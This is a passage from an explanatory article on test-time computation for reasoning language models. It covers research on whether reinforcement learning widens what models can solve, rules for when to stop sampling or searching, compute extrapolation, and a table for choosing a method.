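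On the AIME, base models could already solve nearly every problem that they solved after reinforcement learning. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, raised coverage at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes sampling more efficient without adding new reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that a base model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. They had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. On this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

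The objection is serious for mathematics because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning for the hardest solved problems themselves. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 school word problems and five of six AIME problems, though six is too few to settle much. Their programming results are harder to dismiss, because guesswork almost never passes a full set of unit tests. A model that judges a thousand solutions per problem will also accept some bad ones.

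Later work helps explain why coverage shrinks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 training attempts has only a 15% chance of including a success. Groups without a success give no training signal, while training on easier problems keeps changing the network. Keeping the model close to its base version on the rarely solved problems preserved its ability to solve them.

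In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead used a teacher to supply the solutions the model was missing. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, and showed it the teacher's reasoning for 20 of them before reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, coverage at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Since the new ideas came from the teacher, this result fits Yue's account better than the paper's title suggests.

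*AuXSpec* (2026) is a clearer counterexample, showing that training needn't shrink coverage. The task was to write formal descriptions of what programs should do, which a computer could check by running them. After 256 attempts, the trained model had solved 96.3% of 300 problems and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. However, the starting model had already learned from examples, so this isn't a comparison with a base model, and the gap was narrowing as attempts increased.

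*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the training changes the text. Training a 4-billion-parameter base model had raised its single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The study let the base model write solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, although the combined system has to run both models for every token.

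These experiments measure how many attempts a model takes to reach a solution, which is what matters for most uses. No finite number of samples can prove that a model could never reach one. Someone who can generate only one answer should use the trained model, but someone who has an exact checker and can generate hundreds should test both models, because the less accurate one may solve more problems in that many attempts.

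### Knowing when to stop

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this overthinking and warns that the extra steps waste tokens and sometimes lower accuracy. Kang's tests showed that the extra text usually adds little.

With an exact checker, sampling can stop at the first answer that passes. Deciding when to give up is harder, because each failure is also evidence that the model can't solve the problem. Suppose, as before, that the model has a 4% chance per attempt on half its problems and no chance on the rest. Its first attempt at an unknown problem has a 2% chance of success. After 100 failures, there is only a 1.7% chance that the problem is solvable, and the next attempt has less than a 0.1% chance of success, so the same money would be better spent on a new problem.

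A vote can stop once no other answer can overtake the leader. With a limit of 25 answers, this happens by the time 13 of them match. If the first 13 match, the program can skip the remaining 12 without changing the result.

Written search is the hardest case, because the model itself usually determines when the search ends. A token limit caps the length of the search whether or not it is making progress. A program can also check for signs that progress has stalled, such as the model returning to an approach it has already rejected or checking the same line a third time. Starting over is then often a better use of the remaining tokens.

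### More computation than training used

The result of a comparison at equal compute also depends on how much compute each method gets. Repeated sampling has no built-in limit, but a model trained to reason for up to 100,000 tokens may gain nothing from a million. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) calls continued improvement beyond the training range "compute extrapolation". He argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 lacked it, and that companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

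He sets the starting point N so that 99% of training computation went to tasks that used no more than N each, which keeps a few huge training tasks from distorting the measure. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier trend predicted. If the trend predicted a rise from 60% to 80% and the model reaches 70%, the slope is 0.5.

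*Reasoning Cache*, for example, replaces one continuous text with repeated rounds of reasoning and summarising. This relies on models being better at summarising reasoning than at producing it. Models trained this way kept improving as their reasoning grew to about ten times the length seen in training.

Outsiders can seldom measure a ceiling or slope, because companies don't publish how much computation each training task used. But if Tillman is right, the experiments from 2024 and 2025 understate what long written search can do with a large computation budget, because the models they tested had little practice at using one.

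### Choosing a method

The first step is to measure how often a single answer is right and whether any method can recognise a right answer. Sampling twenty answers to each of a few dozen problems with known solutions gives a usable estimate of both.

| Method | When it fits | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One short answer | The model is nearly always right, or the question is mainly one of fact | After the answer |
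| Sampling with a checker | Single attempts succeed now and then, and a rule can confirm a success | At the first success, or when further attempts cost more than they are likely to gain |
| Sampling with a vote | Nothing can check the answer, but the right one is usually the most common | When no other answer can overtake the leader |
| Written search | The problem has many dependent steps, and the model tends to notice its early mistakes | When an answer passes a check, or the model starts repeating itself |
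| Tree program | A program can store and restore partial solutions and score them reliably, and whole attempts almost never succeed | When a solution passes, or the budget runs out |

Search and repeated sampling combine well. Most reasoning models already search to some degree within their written reasoning, so the practical choice is often between one long answer at a high effort setting and several shorter ones at a lower setting. When a checker exists, it is safer to start with several answers, because they can run at the same time and an early mistake in one doesn't affect the others. One long answer is more likely to work when short attempts keep failing at different points and the model can locate the errors.

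A tree-search program takes the most work to build, so it should have to beat the other methods in a trial with the same problems, model, checker and total cost. That cost must include the scoring requests, the text the program sends back to the model and any samples used to estimate difficulty.
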